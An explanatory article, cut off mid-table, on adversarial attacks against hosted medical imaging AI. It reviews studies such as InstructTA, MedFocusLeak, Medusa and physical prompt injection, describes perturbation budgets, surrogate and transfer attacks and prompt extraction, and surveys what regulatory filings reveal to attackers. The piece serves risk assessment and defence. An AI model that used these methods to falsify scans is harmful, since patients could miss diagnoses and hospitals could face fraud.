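# Attacks on hosted medical imaging AI when the attacker knows the clinical use but not the prompt

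## What is a hosted, task-specific AI service, and how can an image fool it?

A hosted medical imaging service is AI software that runs on its provider's servers. Hospitals send it images over a network and get back findings, measurements or a draft report, but they never hold a copy of the model. Providers usually sell each service for one task, such as finding bleeding on head CT scans. That task and its setting are the service's deployment domain. In some newer services, the model takes a written instruction, called the prompt, along with the image. The provider often writes the prompt and keeps it hidden.

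Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a model give a wrong answer even when a person would not notice them. Researchers call an image altered this way an adversarial example. Attacking a service with a hidden prompt is difficult because the answer depends on both the image and the prompt, and the attacker can change only the image. The deployment domain is much easier to learn than the prompt because the provider advertises it, and an attacker who knows what the service is for can guess roughly what its prompt asks. How useful that guess is depends partly on how the service works internally.

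### The path of one scan

A hypothetical service looks for lung nodules on chest CT scans. Nodules are small round spots in the lung that are mostly harmless but occasionally an early cancer. The scanner produces a few hundred cross-sectional slices and stores them in the hospital's picture archive. A rule in the archive forwards every chest CT to a gateway program, which removes the patient's name and sends the scan to the provider's server. An attacker could insert an altered image at more than one point on this route.

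The server first preprocesses the scan. CT pixels hold values in Hounsfield units, a scale of X-ray density on which air is about −1,000 and water is 0. The provider's software selects a range of that scale, called a window, converts it to 256 grey levels, picks the slices that the model will use and resizes them. *Shape and Substance* (Hadad, 2026), a study of information leaks from models on personal computers, describes two ways of handling size. Older models such as LLaVA v1.5 shrink or stretch every image to a fixed square, such as 336 × 336 pixels. Newer ones such as LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL cut the image into tiles that suit its shape and add a reduced view of the whole, so a square document becomes four tiles and one overview. Both methods change the pixels. Reducing a 512 × 512 slice to 336 × 336, for example, blends neighbouring pixels, so a pattern that an attacker added to the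 original does not reach the model intact.

The model then receives the prepared image and the prompt and generates text, such as a line giving the size and position of a nodule, which is sent back to the hospital. RADIN Health (2026), which sells a cloud-based radiology platform, reports in a press release that results from a partner's X-ray software go straight into the archive as structured reports, and that the software flags suspected fractures before the radiologist opens the study. This order matters for risk because, where software sorts the queue, a wrong answer can delay the review of a scan before anyone has looked at it.

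Software that drafts whole reports may use more than the new scan. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), Harrison.ai describes a tool that combines the current image with relevant earlier images, the patient's history and past reports. The radiologist then reviews, edits and approves the draft. An attacker who alters only the new scan does not control those other inputs, which may contradict the altered scan.

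### The three parts of a vision-language model

The model in the invented service is a vision-language model, which takes an image and text and answers in text. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) write this in *INSTRUCTTA* as y = F(x, p), where x is the image, p the prompt and y the answer. F typically has three components.

The image encoder turns pixels into numerical features. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, describes the common design. The encoder cuts the image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels each, so a 336 × 336 image gives 441 patches. It converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and then adjusts each vector based on all the others so that the features capture both local detail and overall structure. Many developers use an existing encoder instead of training one from scratch, and Hadad gives CLIP and SigLIP, two widely used encoders, as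 typical choices.

The connector, sometimes called a projector or adapter, then converts the image features into the form that the language model uses for words.

The language model then takes the converted image features and the words of the prompt and generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the image, the prompt and all the tokens already produced. A small change in the features can therefore change an early word, which then affects the rest of the sentence.

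In the chest CT service, the prompt might tell the model to list any nodules with their size and location and to use the hospital's report format. The provider's software attaches this prompt to every scan. In the most common design, only the language model receives the prompt, so the encoder produces the same features for a given scan whatever the prompt asks. Other designs use the prompt earlier. Wang and colleagues note that InstructBLIP has a connector that also takes the instruction and extracts the image features most relevant to it. When the encoder works without the prompt, an attacker who distorts its output distorts the evidence for every possible prompt, including a secret one, although the final answer still depends on what the prompt asks about.

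### Imaging devices that have no prompt

Much of the imaging AI that regulators have cleared has a task fixed by training and takes no text input. A classifier takes an image and returns a score for each item on a fixed list of findings. A detector returns a location, such as a box around a suspected fracture. These devices have no prompt for an attacker to guess, so a hospital assessing one can set aside the question of hidden prompts. The lack of a prompt does not make them safe, since image classifiers were the first and most heavily studied targets of adversarial attacks.

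These devices very probably make up most of the US market, since none of the jobs described below needs a written instruction. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026 on the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of AI-enabled devices, of which 1,230 were in radiology. The largest product category, with 305 entries, was automated image processing. Triage and notification software had 86. Another 399 entries were for imaging equipment such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, where the AI typically reduces noise or reconstructs the picture and gives no separate diagnosis. Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025), in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, found that quantitative image analysis was the most common use across 1,016 authorisations.

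The FDA list can't be used to count prompted devices exactly, because none of its six fields, which include the device name, company and product code, records the type of model. FDA staff wrote in 2025 that the agency would explore ways to tag devices that incorporate foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Even that tag would not separate prompted devices from promptless ones. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) covers a cleared product that runs on a foundation model but does a detector's job, which is to detect and localise abnormalities. Aidoc (2026) describes its report-drafting tool as sharing an underlying architecture with its cleared CT triage application. A buyer who wants to know whether a hidden prompt exists has to ask the provider whether any text goes into the model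 along with the image.

The answer is most likely to be yes for report-drafting tools, and in the United States the best-known ones have yet to complete the regulatory process. In March, Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*, reported on what was apparently the first generative model in radiology to receive this designation. Aidoc announced one for its tool in June, and Harrison.ai did so in November. The designation speeds up development and review, but Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that it is neither clearance nor approval, and Harrison.ai describes its tool as investigational. The FDA has cleared at least one device that contains a language model, but it is a diabetes app that helps patients adjust insulin and does not read scans (Steptoe, *The Weekly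 Inference*).

The FDA is preparing for more devices that depend on generative AI, and in August 2026 its officials published a discussion paper on them (FDA, 2026). A legal summary, Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), includes prompts among the parts of such a device that could change over time. For risk assessment, this means that the prompt can be a working component of a medical device, with its own versions, and that test results from one version may not hold for the next.

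### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An attacker who could repaint a scan at will could fool anyone, radiologists included. Research on adversarial examples therefore limits the change. If x is the original image, x′ the altered one and ε the perturbation budget, then for every pixel i:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

The attacker can change each pixel's value by at most ε. Any number of pixels can change, and in practice nearly all of them do.

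Studies often set the budget at 8/255, which lets each pixel change by up to eight grey levels. Pixel values in an 8-bit greyscale image run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A pixel with the value 120 may therefore end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and one with the value 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since values cannot go below zero. Software commonly divides pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, and on that scale the budget is about 0.031, or 3% of the full range. Wang and colleagues write the same budget as 8.

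For CT, the change that a budget of 8/255 permits in the underlying scan depends on the window used to convert the scan to an 8-bit image. If the provider maps a lung window 1,500 Hounsfield units wide onto 256 grey levels, eight levels correspond to about 47 units. With a soft-tissue window 400 units wide, they correspond to about 13. Readers of a study therefore need to know the window as well as the fraction to work out how much the scan could change.

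A simplified calculation shows how such a small change can matter. Suppose that one feature in the model is a weighted sum of all 112,896 pixels in a 336 × 336 greyscale image, with every weight equal to either +0.001 or −0.001. Random noise of 8/255 per pixel mostly cancels out and typically shifts the feature by about 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every pixel that has a positive weight and lower every pixel that has a negative one by the same amount. The changes then add up instead of cancelling, and the feature shifts by about 3.5, which is 336 times as much. Real encoders are not simple sums, but this build-up of tiny coordinated changes is a standard explanation of why they fail. It also explains why a model that copes well with ordinary scanner noise may still be easy to attack.

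In a real network, attackers find the right direction for each pixel using gradients, which measure how the model's output would respond to a small change in each input. Wang and colleagues repeat the calculation 100 times. Each time, they move the pixels one grey level in the useful direction, then limit each pixel's total change from its original value to eight levels.

They also measured how the attack success rate changed with the budget, using ordinary photographs and the open model BLIP-2. An attack counted as a success when GPT-4 judged that the model's answer described the same things as the text the attacker wanted. The success rate was 12.7% with a budget of 2, 34.9% with 4 and 51.9% with 8. It reached about 60% at 16 and was no higher at 64, by which point the changes were visible to the naked eye. Most of the gain came while the changes were still hard to see. These rates for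 photographs do not carry over directly to CT scans.

An attack may aim at any error or at a particular one. Against the chest CT service, an untargeted attack succeeds if the report is wrong in any way, even absurdly. A targeted attack needs one chosen wrong answer, for example a clean report on a patient who has a nodule. That is harder to achieve and more dangerous, since an absurd report invites a second look and a plausible one does not. Wang and colleagues express the targeted aim as a maximisation:

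maximise S( F(x′, p), yₜ ) while no pixel changes by more than ε

Here yₜ is the answer the attacker wants, and S measures how close in meaning the model's actual answer is to yₜ. The formula includes the prompt p, so an attacker who does not have p cannot calculate the quantity to be maximised and has to use a substitute for that quantity.

### Access, surrogates and transfer

How an attacker fools the model depends on their access to it. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's full structure and parameters and can compute gradients directly. This isn't possible with a hosted service unless someone leaks the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows some parts of the target but not others. Wang and colleagues study a grey-box case in which the attacker knows the image encoder and the deployment domain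 but not the prompt.

An attacker without gradients from the target can query it repeatedly with slightly different images and work out from the answers which changes help. Alternatively, the attacker can build the adversarial example on a surrogate model, run locally, and then submit the finished image to the real service. If the image works there too, it has transferred. Transfer happens because models with the same or similar components tend to respond to the same distortions. In cross-prompt transfer, the image also works under prompts that the attacker did not use to make it.

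In the BLIP-2 tests, a method that relied on queries alone produced no successes in 1,000 attempts, while a transfer method that used a copy of BLIP-2's own image encoder produced 414. The tests covered only one query method on one model, so they don't show that queries never work. But limiting the number of queries does not by itself protect a provider against transfer attacks, because the attacker does the work offline and may need to submit only one image.

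### What a threat model states

Security researchers set out such assumptions in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In Hadad's study, the attacker wants to infer what sort of picture the victim is processing. The attacker has a program running on the victim's computer without administrator rights. The program can time the model's work and, in a stronger version, monitor the processor's memory cache, but it cannot open the image. A hospital that sends scans to a remote server faces a different attacker, so it would learn little about its own risk from Hadad's results.

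For the chest CT service, the attacker's goal might be a report that omits a nodule. The attacker would know the deployment domain and perhaps the image encoder, but not the prompt or the language model. They could alter one scan within the budget before preprocessing, and might be able to submit test scans and read the results. Each of these assumptions affects the success rate. The 51.9% rate on BLIP-2, for instance, was achieved by an attacker who had a copy of the target's image encoder and whose altered image reached the model without further changes.

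## What does the attacker know, and what stays hidden?

Wang and colleagues introduced the attacker who knows a service's purpose but not its prompt in their paper on InstructTA, first posted in December 2023 and since revised. This attacker knows the image encoder and the deployment domain (their example is CT image diagnosis), but not the prompt or the language model. The attacker builds a surrogate model around the encoder and uses the domain to write prompts that such a service would probably use.

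The attacker described as someone who "knows only the domain" also knows the encoder, which is harder to find out and matters a great deal to the result. On the open model BLIP-2, a simpler transfer method that used the encoder but no guessed prompt succeeded 414 times in 1,000. InstructTA, which added guessed prompts among other changes, succeeded 519 times.

Wang and colleagues also used the target's encoder in their attacks on all six models. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 share one encoder, which the surrogate also used. CogVLM, LLaVA-1.5 and Otter have different encoders, and Wang and colleagues present their results on these three as a sign that the attack can work without a matching encoder. But their attack, InstructTA, has one component that compares image features under the guessed prompts and another that matches the image directly to the text the attacker wants. The text-matching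 component still used the target's own encoder for these three models, so none of the six tests involved an attacker who knew only the domain.

The experiments targeted six general-purpose models and no specialised service. GPT-4 inferred the likely prompt from the answer the attacker wanted, not from a description of what a service does.

### Do the premises hold?

Wang and colleagues argue that attackers can easily learn the domain because providers often host these models as task-specific services. This is their safest premise, since providers advertise what their products do. But the advertisements may be imprecise. "CT diagnosis" covers bleeding in the head, nodules in the lung and much else. Even an attacker who knows that a product analyzes chest CT scans may not know whether its prompt covers nodules alone or every visible abnormality.

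The claim that prompts stay private is plausible, but it has been asserted rather than shown. Wang and colleagues describe prompts as often proprietary. In *Medusa*, a study of attacks on medical AI that looks up reference material, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume that the provider writes the prompt in advance and keeps it out of users' reach. Neither team surveyed providers. Providers do have good reasons to keep prompts private. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that developers craft these instructions carefully and that they may matter for security. NIST also lists prompt extraction, the theft of those instructions, as an attack, so a prompt that a provider wants to keep secret may still be exposed.

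The assumption that the attacker knows the encoder is the weakest one for medical services. According to Wang and colleagues, developers often name the encoder in technical reports. Their example is FireLLaVA, a commercial model with a customised language model and a widely used CLIP encoder. But FireLLaVA is open source, so anyone can inspect its parts. A company that sells a closed imaging service may not publish a comparable report. It may also have retrained a public encoder on medical scans, and then an attacker who learns the encoder's name still doesn't have the version in use.

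InstructTA assumes that the attacker knows the model's image encoder but not the prompt. A leaked prompt would give a real attacker more information than that, which raises the risk. If the encoder is secret, the attacker has less information, and success rates from tests with a matching encoder are probably too high. Someone assessing a service needs to check separately whether the prompt can leak and whether the encoder is secret.

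Equipment is not much of an obstacle. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on a single workstation graphics card with 48 GB of memory, and the attack calls GPT-4 only twice for each answer the attacker wants. It also needs an image generator to draw a picture of that answer. They used Stable Diffusion to generate everyday scenes, but generating a convincing CT scan of a chosen condition would be a different task.

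### How other studies describe the attacker

*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) presents MedFocusLeak, an attack that alters the background of a medical image and leaves the diagnostic area alone. The paper assumes an attacker who can reach the model only through its public interface. The attacker knows that the model takes an image and text and returns text, knows common preprocessing steps such as resizing and windowing, and can run open models as surrogates. The provider sets the prompt templates, may limit queries and can keep logs.

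The attack by Ghosh and colleagues starts with the prompt, although it sounds like a hidden-prompt attack. The attacker gives the image and the clinical prompt to a GPT-4 model, which writes a plausible wrong diagnosis that the rest of the attack uses as its target. The threat model also allows the attacker to change the prompt, although the evaluation used the same prompt for the clean and the altered image. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the attack works when the attacker has to guess the prompt.

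Medusa attacks a retrieval-augmented system, which searches a knowledge base for related material, such as earlier reports, and passes what it finds to a language model that writes the answer. The attacker knows that the system is medical, understands the general workflow and may know that a CLIP-like model matches images to text. The attacker doesn't know the model's parameters or the exact settings of the search. Shang and colleagues assume that the attacker can send queries but can't alter the provider's prompt, reasoning that the provider would probably notice any tampering. In the system they describe, the search compares image features with entries in the knowledge base and doesn't use the prompt, so keeping the prompt secret doesn't protect the search.

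Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assume an attacker who knows much less than the attackers in the other three teams' work. Their targets are systems that use a camera, such as an assistant that gives directions in a shopping centre. The attacker knows only public facts, such as the name of the model or system, cannot rent, copy or probe the device, and never learns what its user asks. But the attacker can put an ordinary object printed with text, such as a poster or a paper bag, in the camera's view. The model may then treat the text as an instruction.

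The attacker prepares offline, testing texts on other models and keeping those that the models read reliably and act on. They then look for a spot where the target model is likely to pick up the text without it seeming odd to people nearby. The system's name can also be useful. In a small experiment, Ling and colleagues told each of four models to assume a name and found that it tended to follow printed commands that matched that name.

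They write the attacker's aim as a maximisation over the printed text t:

maximise the average, over possible prompts p, of L( f(x ⊕ t, p), y* )

Here x is the scene, x ⊕ t is the scene with the text placed in it, f is the model and y* is the outcome the attacker wants. L measures how close the model's output is to y*. The objective for a targeted attack on the chest CT service contained one particular prompt, but this one averages over prompts because the attacker wants a single text that works whatever the user asks.

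| Study and attack | What the attacker knows | What stays hidden | Queries to the target | What the attacker may alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, InstructTA | Image encoder and deployment domain | Prompt and language model | None needed before the final image | The image |
| Ghosh and colleagues, MedFocusLeak | Type of input and output, common preprocessing and, in the method as run, the clinical prompt | Parameters, gradients and training data | None or a few | The image; the threat model also allows the prompt |
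| Shang and colleagues, Medusa | Medical domain and general design of the retrieval system | Parameters and retrieval settings | Allowed | The user's input, in practice the image |
| Ling and colleagues, physical prompt injection | Public facts such as the system's name | Model internals and the user's question | None | Objects in the scene, by adding printed text |

The physical attack shows that an attacker can succeed with very little information. Across ten models, it succeeded in 70% to 98% of simulated trials, and in more than 80% of trials with a camera on a ground vehicle. The tasks included question answering, planning and navigation, and none was medical. The attack also needs readable text, which a radiologist might well notice, and a poster on a wall would not appear in a CT scan. The nearest medical equivalent might be writing in a photograph of a skin lesion, or text added to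 the image file, but Ling and colleagues tested neither.

The phrase "unknown prompt" is also ambiguous. In their threat model, Ling and colleagues count a question as known even if the attacker knows only its general meaning. By that rule, an attacker who learns from a brochure that a service looks for lung nodules already knows a good part of the prompt, but Wang and colleagues would still call it unknown. If the service has a single purpose, the attacker can probably infer most of what the prompt asks from the domain, and mainly the wording, the report format and any extra instructions stay hidden. The attacker can infer far less from the domain of a general assistant, and in that case the two definitions differ much less.

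### Where the case fits in NIST's taxonomy

Security teams need a common vocabulary to record such differences, and NIST's taxonomy is a widely available one. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The altered chest CT is easy to classify on most of these points. The attack happens at deployment, after training. Its goal is an integrity violation, which means making the system produce the output the attacker wants. The attacker needs testing data control, NIST's term for the ability to change the inputs a deployed model receives. An attack that uses altered inputs in this way is called evasion. NIST lists query access as a separate capability.

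The InstructTA attacker has grey-box knowledge. One of NIST's examples of grey-box knowledge is an attacker who knows the feature representation, the form into which a system converts its inputs before the main model uses them. NIST notes that this assumption matters in healthcare, among other fields. Knowing the image encoder is close to knowing the feature representation. None of NIST's examples involves a hidden prompt, so a risk register that records only "grey-box" would omit the distinctive fact that the attacker doesn't know the prompt.

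The label "black-box" can be just as uninformative. NIST reserves it for attackers with minimal or no knowledge. Both medical studies use it, yet Medusa's attacker understands the retrieval design and MedFocusLeak's uses the clinical prompt. Under a strict reading, both would be closer to grey-box. Readers comparing results learn more from a list of what each attacker knows and doesn't know than from the label.

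The taxonomy's division by type of system fits this attack less well. NIST separates predictive AI, such as a classifier that labels an image, from generative AI, which produces content such as text. Its index lists evasion only under predictive AI. Under generative AI, the integrity violations are kinds of poisoning (tampering with training data or the model), prompt injection and misaligned outputs. A model that drafts a CT report is generative, so an altered scan has no obvious entry there. A hospital that checked only the generative list could miss this attack.

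Evasion is still the sensible category, because NIST says that many attacks on predictive systems also apply to generative ones, and that generative models can carry out predictive tasks. The gap in the index may also be unintentional, since NIST posted a notice in June 2025 reporting an error on one of the index pages. Ling and colleagues' attack belongs in a different category, probably indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in outside material that the system takes in. A printed sign and an altered pixel both reach the model as part of an image, but the sign works because the model reads it. A defence that removes small pixel changes would leave the sign legible.

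### When the assumption changes

Some services let a radiologist type a question about a scan. The model receives that question along with the provider's hidden instructions. Knowing the clinical use narrows the possible questions, but someone who altered the scan earlier still can't be sure whether the radiologist will ask about a fracture or request a comparison with last year's images. Wang and colleagues' tests cover little of this variety, because their 11 real prompts all ask for a description or interpretation of the whole picture. An attack that works across those prompts might still fail when a doctor asks about one small region.

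The attacker may also be the person asking the question. Wang and colleagues mention insurance fraud as a motive, and Shang and colleagues describe someone fabricating evidence of a misdiagnosis to claim against a hospital. An attacker with an account on the service could choose the question as well as the image, so only the provider's own instructions would stay hidden. They would also see the answer and could try again.

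If the provider attaches the same prompt to every scan, the attacker has only one unknown text to guess. This arrangement is closest to the InstructTA assumption. The fixed prompt makes the service consistent for hospitals, but it also means that an adversarial image that works once will probably keep working until the provider changes the prompt, the model or the preprocessing. Reports can also reveal parts of the prompt. If every report lists a nodule's size, then its location, then follow-up advice, a customer can infer that the prompt, or the software around it, specifies those items in that order.

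Repeated access helps such an attacker, but how much is unclear. NIST reports that recent query-based attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but those attacks use the model's confidence scores or final labels. A drafted report may contain neither in a usable form, so the figure is a poor guide to how many scans an attacker would need to submit to a report-writing service.

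A prompt could also leak, for example through a support document or a prompt extraction attack. The attacker could then use the real prompt instead of guesses when building the image. The attack would still be grey-box, because the service's full response also depends on the language model, so the attacker couldn't calculate it. NIST similarly notes that model extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to learn about its design and parameters, is often a step towards a stronger attack. A provider that treats a leaked prompt only as a loss of intellectual property would overlook this use of it.

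An insider at the provider may have the prompt, the model's parameters and the preprocessing code, which would make the attack white-box. NIST says researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case. But an engineer with permission to change the prompt or the code could make the service give wrong answers without altering any scan. NIST treats control of the model and control of the source code as separate capabilities, and protecting against them depends more on staff permissions and change records than on image security.

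A hospital staff member with access to the picture archive might be able to alter a scan and read the resulting report, but would know no more about the prompt or encoder than any other customer. If that person can also identify the encoder, they closely match the InstructTA attacker, and they already have a way to get an altered image into the service.

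## What does public information reveal about a clinical imaging service?

The InstructTA attacker knows two things, the deployment domain and the image encoder. Public documents usually describe the domain in detail but rarely identify the encoder. Companies publish the domain because regulators require much of this information and hospitals need it to use the product safely. They seldom publish the prompt, the preprocessing, the score at which the software raises an alert, or the base model (the general model they built the product from).

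### FDA records and 510(k) summaries

Most imaging AI reaches the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale (the predicate). The FDA then publishes a short database record and, in most cases, a 510(k) summary written by the company. A July 2026 entry in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database consists of little more than the product's name, the company, a product code, two dates and a yes or no on whether the FDA authorised a change control plan. Such a plan lets the company make agreed changes without a new submission. The product code identifies the type of job, such as triage or image processing, but the record does not describe the model.

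The summary contains far more. In a summary for a CT triage device, released by the FDA (2026) in January, the company lists the scan type, body regions, age group (18 and over), 11 findings and intended users. It describes the output as a flag for each suspected finding with an unmarked preview image. It also breaks down the test set of 1,769 scans from six US sites by age, sex, scanner maker and slice thickness.

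The same document has almost nothing on how the software prepares an image. It gives the slice thickness of the test scans, 0.5 to 5 mm, but not which window the software applies or how it resizes a slice. The cybersecurity paragraph mentions penetration testing and a list of software components, but not deliberately altered images.

The alert thresholds are missing too. The company does report accuracy at five operating points, which are settings that trade missed findings against false alarms. For abdominal and pelvic abscesses, the most sensitive setting caught 99.3% of cases and wrongly flagged 12.8% of scans without one. The most specific setting caught 94.2% and wrongly flagged 1.4%. An attacker who wants the software to miss an abscess can't tell from these figures how far the model's score has to fall, or which setting the hospital chose.

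Such gaps are normal. The FDA warns on its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page that summaries leave out most of what companies may submit. The list on that page also lags behind clearances. When MedTech Dive (2026) downloaded it in May, the FDA had last updated it in early March.

Some services have no FDA record. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA regulates only a subset of healthcare AI as medical devices. Report-drafting tools that the FDA has not yet cleared have no 510(k) summary either, so outsiders learn about them mainly from their makers.

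### How far do summaries name the underlying model?

Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), a survey by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, found only two 510(k) summaries containing the phrase "foundation model" as of May 1, 2026, both from Aidoc. It also found that some companies publicly promote foundation models but describe their cleared products to the FDA in generic terms such as "deep learning". FDA and company documents confirm this for two earlier Aidoc products.

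The first is a tool that flags rib fractures on CT. In the December 2024 clearance summary published by the FDA, the entry for the algorithm reads "Artificial intelligence algorithm with database of images." Two months later, Aidoc (2025) announced that the clearance covered a new version built on its CARE1 foundation model. On another page, Aidoc says it retrained the tool with an extra pre-training layer. The summary mentions changes to the training process, but not the foundation model or the extra layer.

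The second is a tool for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The FDA's May 2025 summary of it contains the same generic entry for the algorithm and a statement that the new and old versions used the same deep learning algorithm design (FDA, 2025). The tool then served as the predicate for the 11-finding device. In the FDA's January 2026 summary, the company describes both products as fine-tuned from a locked foundation model, meaning one that does not change in use. Anyone relying on the 2025 summary would probably have wrongly concluded that the tool did not use a foundation model. Even the 2026 description gives no architecture, size or encoder.

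Innolitics calls the generic wording a calculated strategy to make equivalence easier to show and to keep information from competitors. That is plausible, and the firm knows the field, but it also sells advice on how to word these submissions. The documents don't show why the wording was chosen. It may simply be template text, since the entry for the algorithm is identical in the rib-fracture and dissection summaries, for both the new and old versions.

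The survey's total of 14 devices is less certain than its two explicit cases. Innolitics counted four of the 14 because their summaries mention a transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) or self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data. Neither proves that a product is built on a foundation model. Innolitics inferred another eight from press releases, research papers or the breadth of the product. It acknowledges that one of these eight, a pathology product authorised in 2021, runs on an older design than the foundation model its maker later published.

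According to Innolitics, the maker of one chest X-ray tool in the survey disclosed in its summary that it had replaced a convolutional image encoder, an older design, with one based on a vision transformer. This narrows the possibilities for an attacker, but many encoders are based on vision transformers.

Companies tend to be more open in their publicity than in FDA summaries. For example, DeepHealth publicised the foundation model behind its chest X-ray product, as Hall (2026) reported in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*. An outsider looking for the base model would do better to start with press releases.

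### The FDA's plan to tag foundation models

Carey (2025), in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, reported that the FDA had added 211 devices to its public list in that July's update and planned to tag devices built on foundation models. The FDA intended the tag to help clinicians and patients recognise when a device contains a large language model. It encouraged companies to include the necessary information in their public summaries, but did not require this or set a deadline.

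The tag does not appear to be in use yet. Innolitics still described it as planned in May 2026. The FDA did not mention tagging when it announced its August discussion paper, although the paper covers foundation models. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper sets no current regulatory expectations, so it creates no duty to disclose a base model. Mondaq reports that an FDA official has said the agency is aiming for formal guidance.

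The tag could also miss devices. The FDA compiles its list mainly by searching summaries for AI-related terms and checking device classifications. If it identified foundation models the same way, it would have missed the rib-fracture tool. Asking every applicant directly would work better, although some could answer only in part. Many generative devices are built on another company's foundation model, and Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that such models often come with limited information about their training data or architecture.

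### Product pages and instructions for use

Product pages are the easiest source to find and the least consistent. They typically list the findings, headline accuracy and compatible hospital systems, with some screenshots. A page's scope may not correspond to any one clearance. An Aidoc page on CT triage lists 14 findings, while the January 2026 summary lists 11, presumably because the page combines several cleared products. Someone who relied on the page alone could misjudge which findings the task includes.

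Publicity for a report-drafting tool can reveal much about its prompt. The generative chest X-ray model that Hall covered in March reportedly makes a comprehensive first assessment of the image before drafting its report. An outsider can infer from that description that the prompt covers the whole image rather than one disease. A sample report on a product page would give anyone the same clues to the prompt that customers get from real reports.

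Instructions for use are the manual that comes with the device. They usually cover the intended patients and users, the scans the software accepts, the meaning of each output and the conditions in which it may fail. The failure conditions matter most to clinicians. In testing the rib-fracture tool, for instance, the company excluded scans with motion or severe metal artefacts, so its accuracy figures don't apply to those scans. Manuals rarely describe the steps between receiving an image and analysing it, and manufacturers have no reason to include the prompt in a manual for radiologists, who never see it.

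### Validation papers, model cards and procurement notices

A validation paper reports a test of a product on patients' scans. It is the public source most likely to contain technical detail, because journals want other researchers to be able to repeat the work. CLAIM, a widely used checklist for studies of AI in medical imaging, includes the preprocessing, the model's structure and how its starting parameters were set. The last item can identify a public encoder. Papers on vision-language models sometimes print the full prompt. But many papers on commercial products come from hospitals that had no access to the model's internals, and these may give only a product name and version number. A paper can also be out of date, since the company may have changed the prompt or the model after the study.

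Model cards are short, standardised descriptions of a model's purpose, test results and limitations. Developers who release open models often name the base model and encoder in the card, since users need both to run the model. A card for a closed medical product is more likely to cover the intended use, the patients in the test data and known weaknesses. The FDA included a sample card for AI devices in its draft guidance of January 2025 and suggested that public summaries state the class of model, but companies don't have to follow the guidance.

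A public hospital that wants to buy imaging AI may have to publish a procurement notice describing what it needs, such as the type of scan, the findings, the yearly number of examinations and the connection to its picture archive. It may later publish the winning bidder's name and the price. These notices contain little about the model, but they link a product to a particular hospital, which the other documents seldom do. The service the hospital bought may do more or less than it asked for in the tender.

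### What the rules require

US rules require a 510(k) summary to explain how the device works and state its intended use, including, where appropriate, the patients it is for. They do not specifically require the summary to include the model's architecture or the prompt. A company can instead file a statement promising to send safety and effectiveness information, with trade secrets removed, to anyone who asks in writing. For triage software, a separate regulation requires the labelling to cover the patient population, the intended user, suitable equipment and images, the test results and situations in which the device may fail. The company gives this labelling to customers but does not have to post it online.

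The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires instructions for use to state the device's intended purpose, patient groups, intended users, performance and remaining risks. A manufacturer with a website must make its safety and performance information available there. But the regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class. Imaging software usually falls below that class, so many imaging products sold in Europe have no public document comparable to a 510(k) summary.

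The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including a duty to inform the organisations that use them about accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and suitable input data. Those duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on those models, with some exceptions for open models. A device maker may therefore learn the architecture of its base model without having to tell the public. None of these laws requires a company to publish its prompt.

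Clinicians need most of what the rules make public. A children's hospital can see from the January 2026 summary that the device is meant only for adults. A radiology department can check whether its scanners resemble those used in the test, and treat the reported accuracy with more caution if they don't. Patients and their representatives can find out whether a device uses AI and what its maker tested it for, which matters if they need to question a missed diagnosis.

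Disclosure helps an attacker, but hiding the clinical domain would harm safe use and would hardly work, since a company has to tell customers what it sells. Whether to name the base model is a harder question, because the name would help an attacker choose a surrogate but would also help a hospital find out which of its products share a weakness when researchers discover one. A public tag that records only whether a device uses a foundation model would help an attacker very little. The exact name and version are more sensitive, and a company can give those to hospitals in confidence.

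### A worked profile of an invented service

Suppose the provider of the hypothetical service that looks for lung nodules on chest CT sells it in Europe. The provider has published instructions for use, one validation paper and a product page with a sample report, and a public hospital has published a notice that it bought the service. All of these documents are invented. An outsider could use them to fill in the profile below. "Stated" means that a document gives the fact directly, "inferred" means that the reader had to work it out, and "unknown" means that the reader can't tell from the documents.

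| Item | What the outsider has | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image type and body part | Chest CT without contrast | Stated | Instructions for use |
| Patient group | Adults | Stated | Instructions for use |
| Findings | Lung nodules of 4 mm or more | Stated | Instructions for use |
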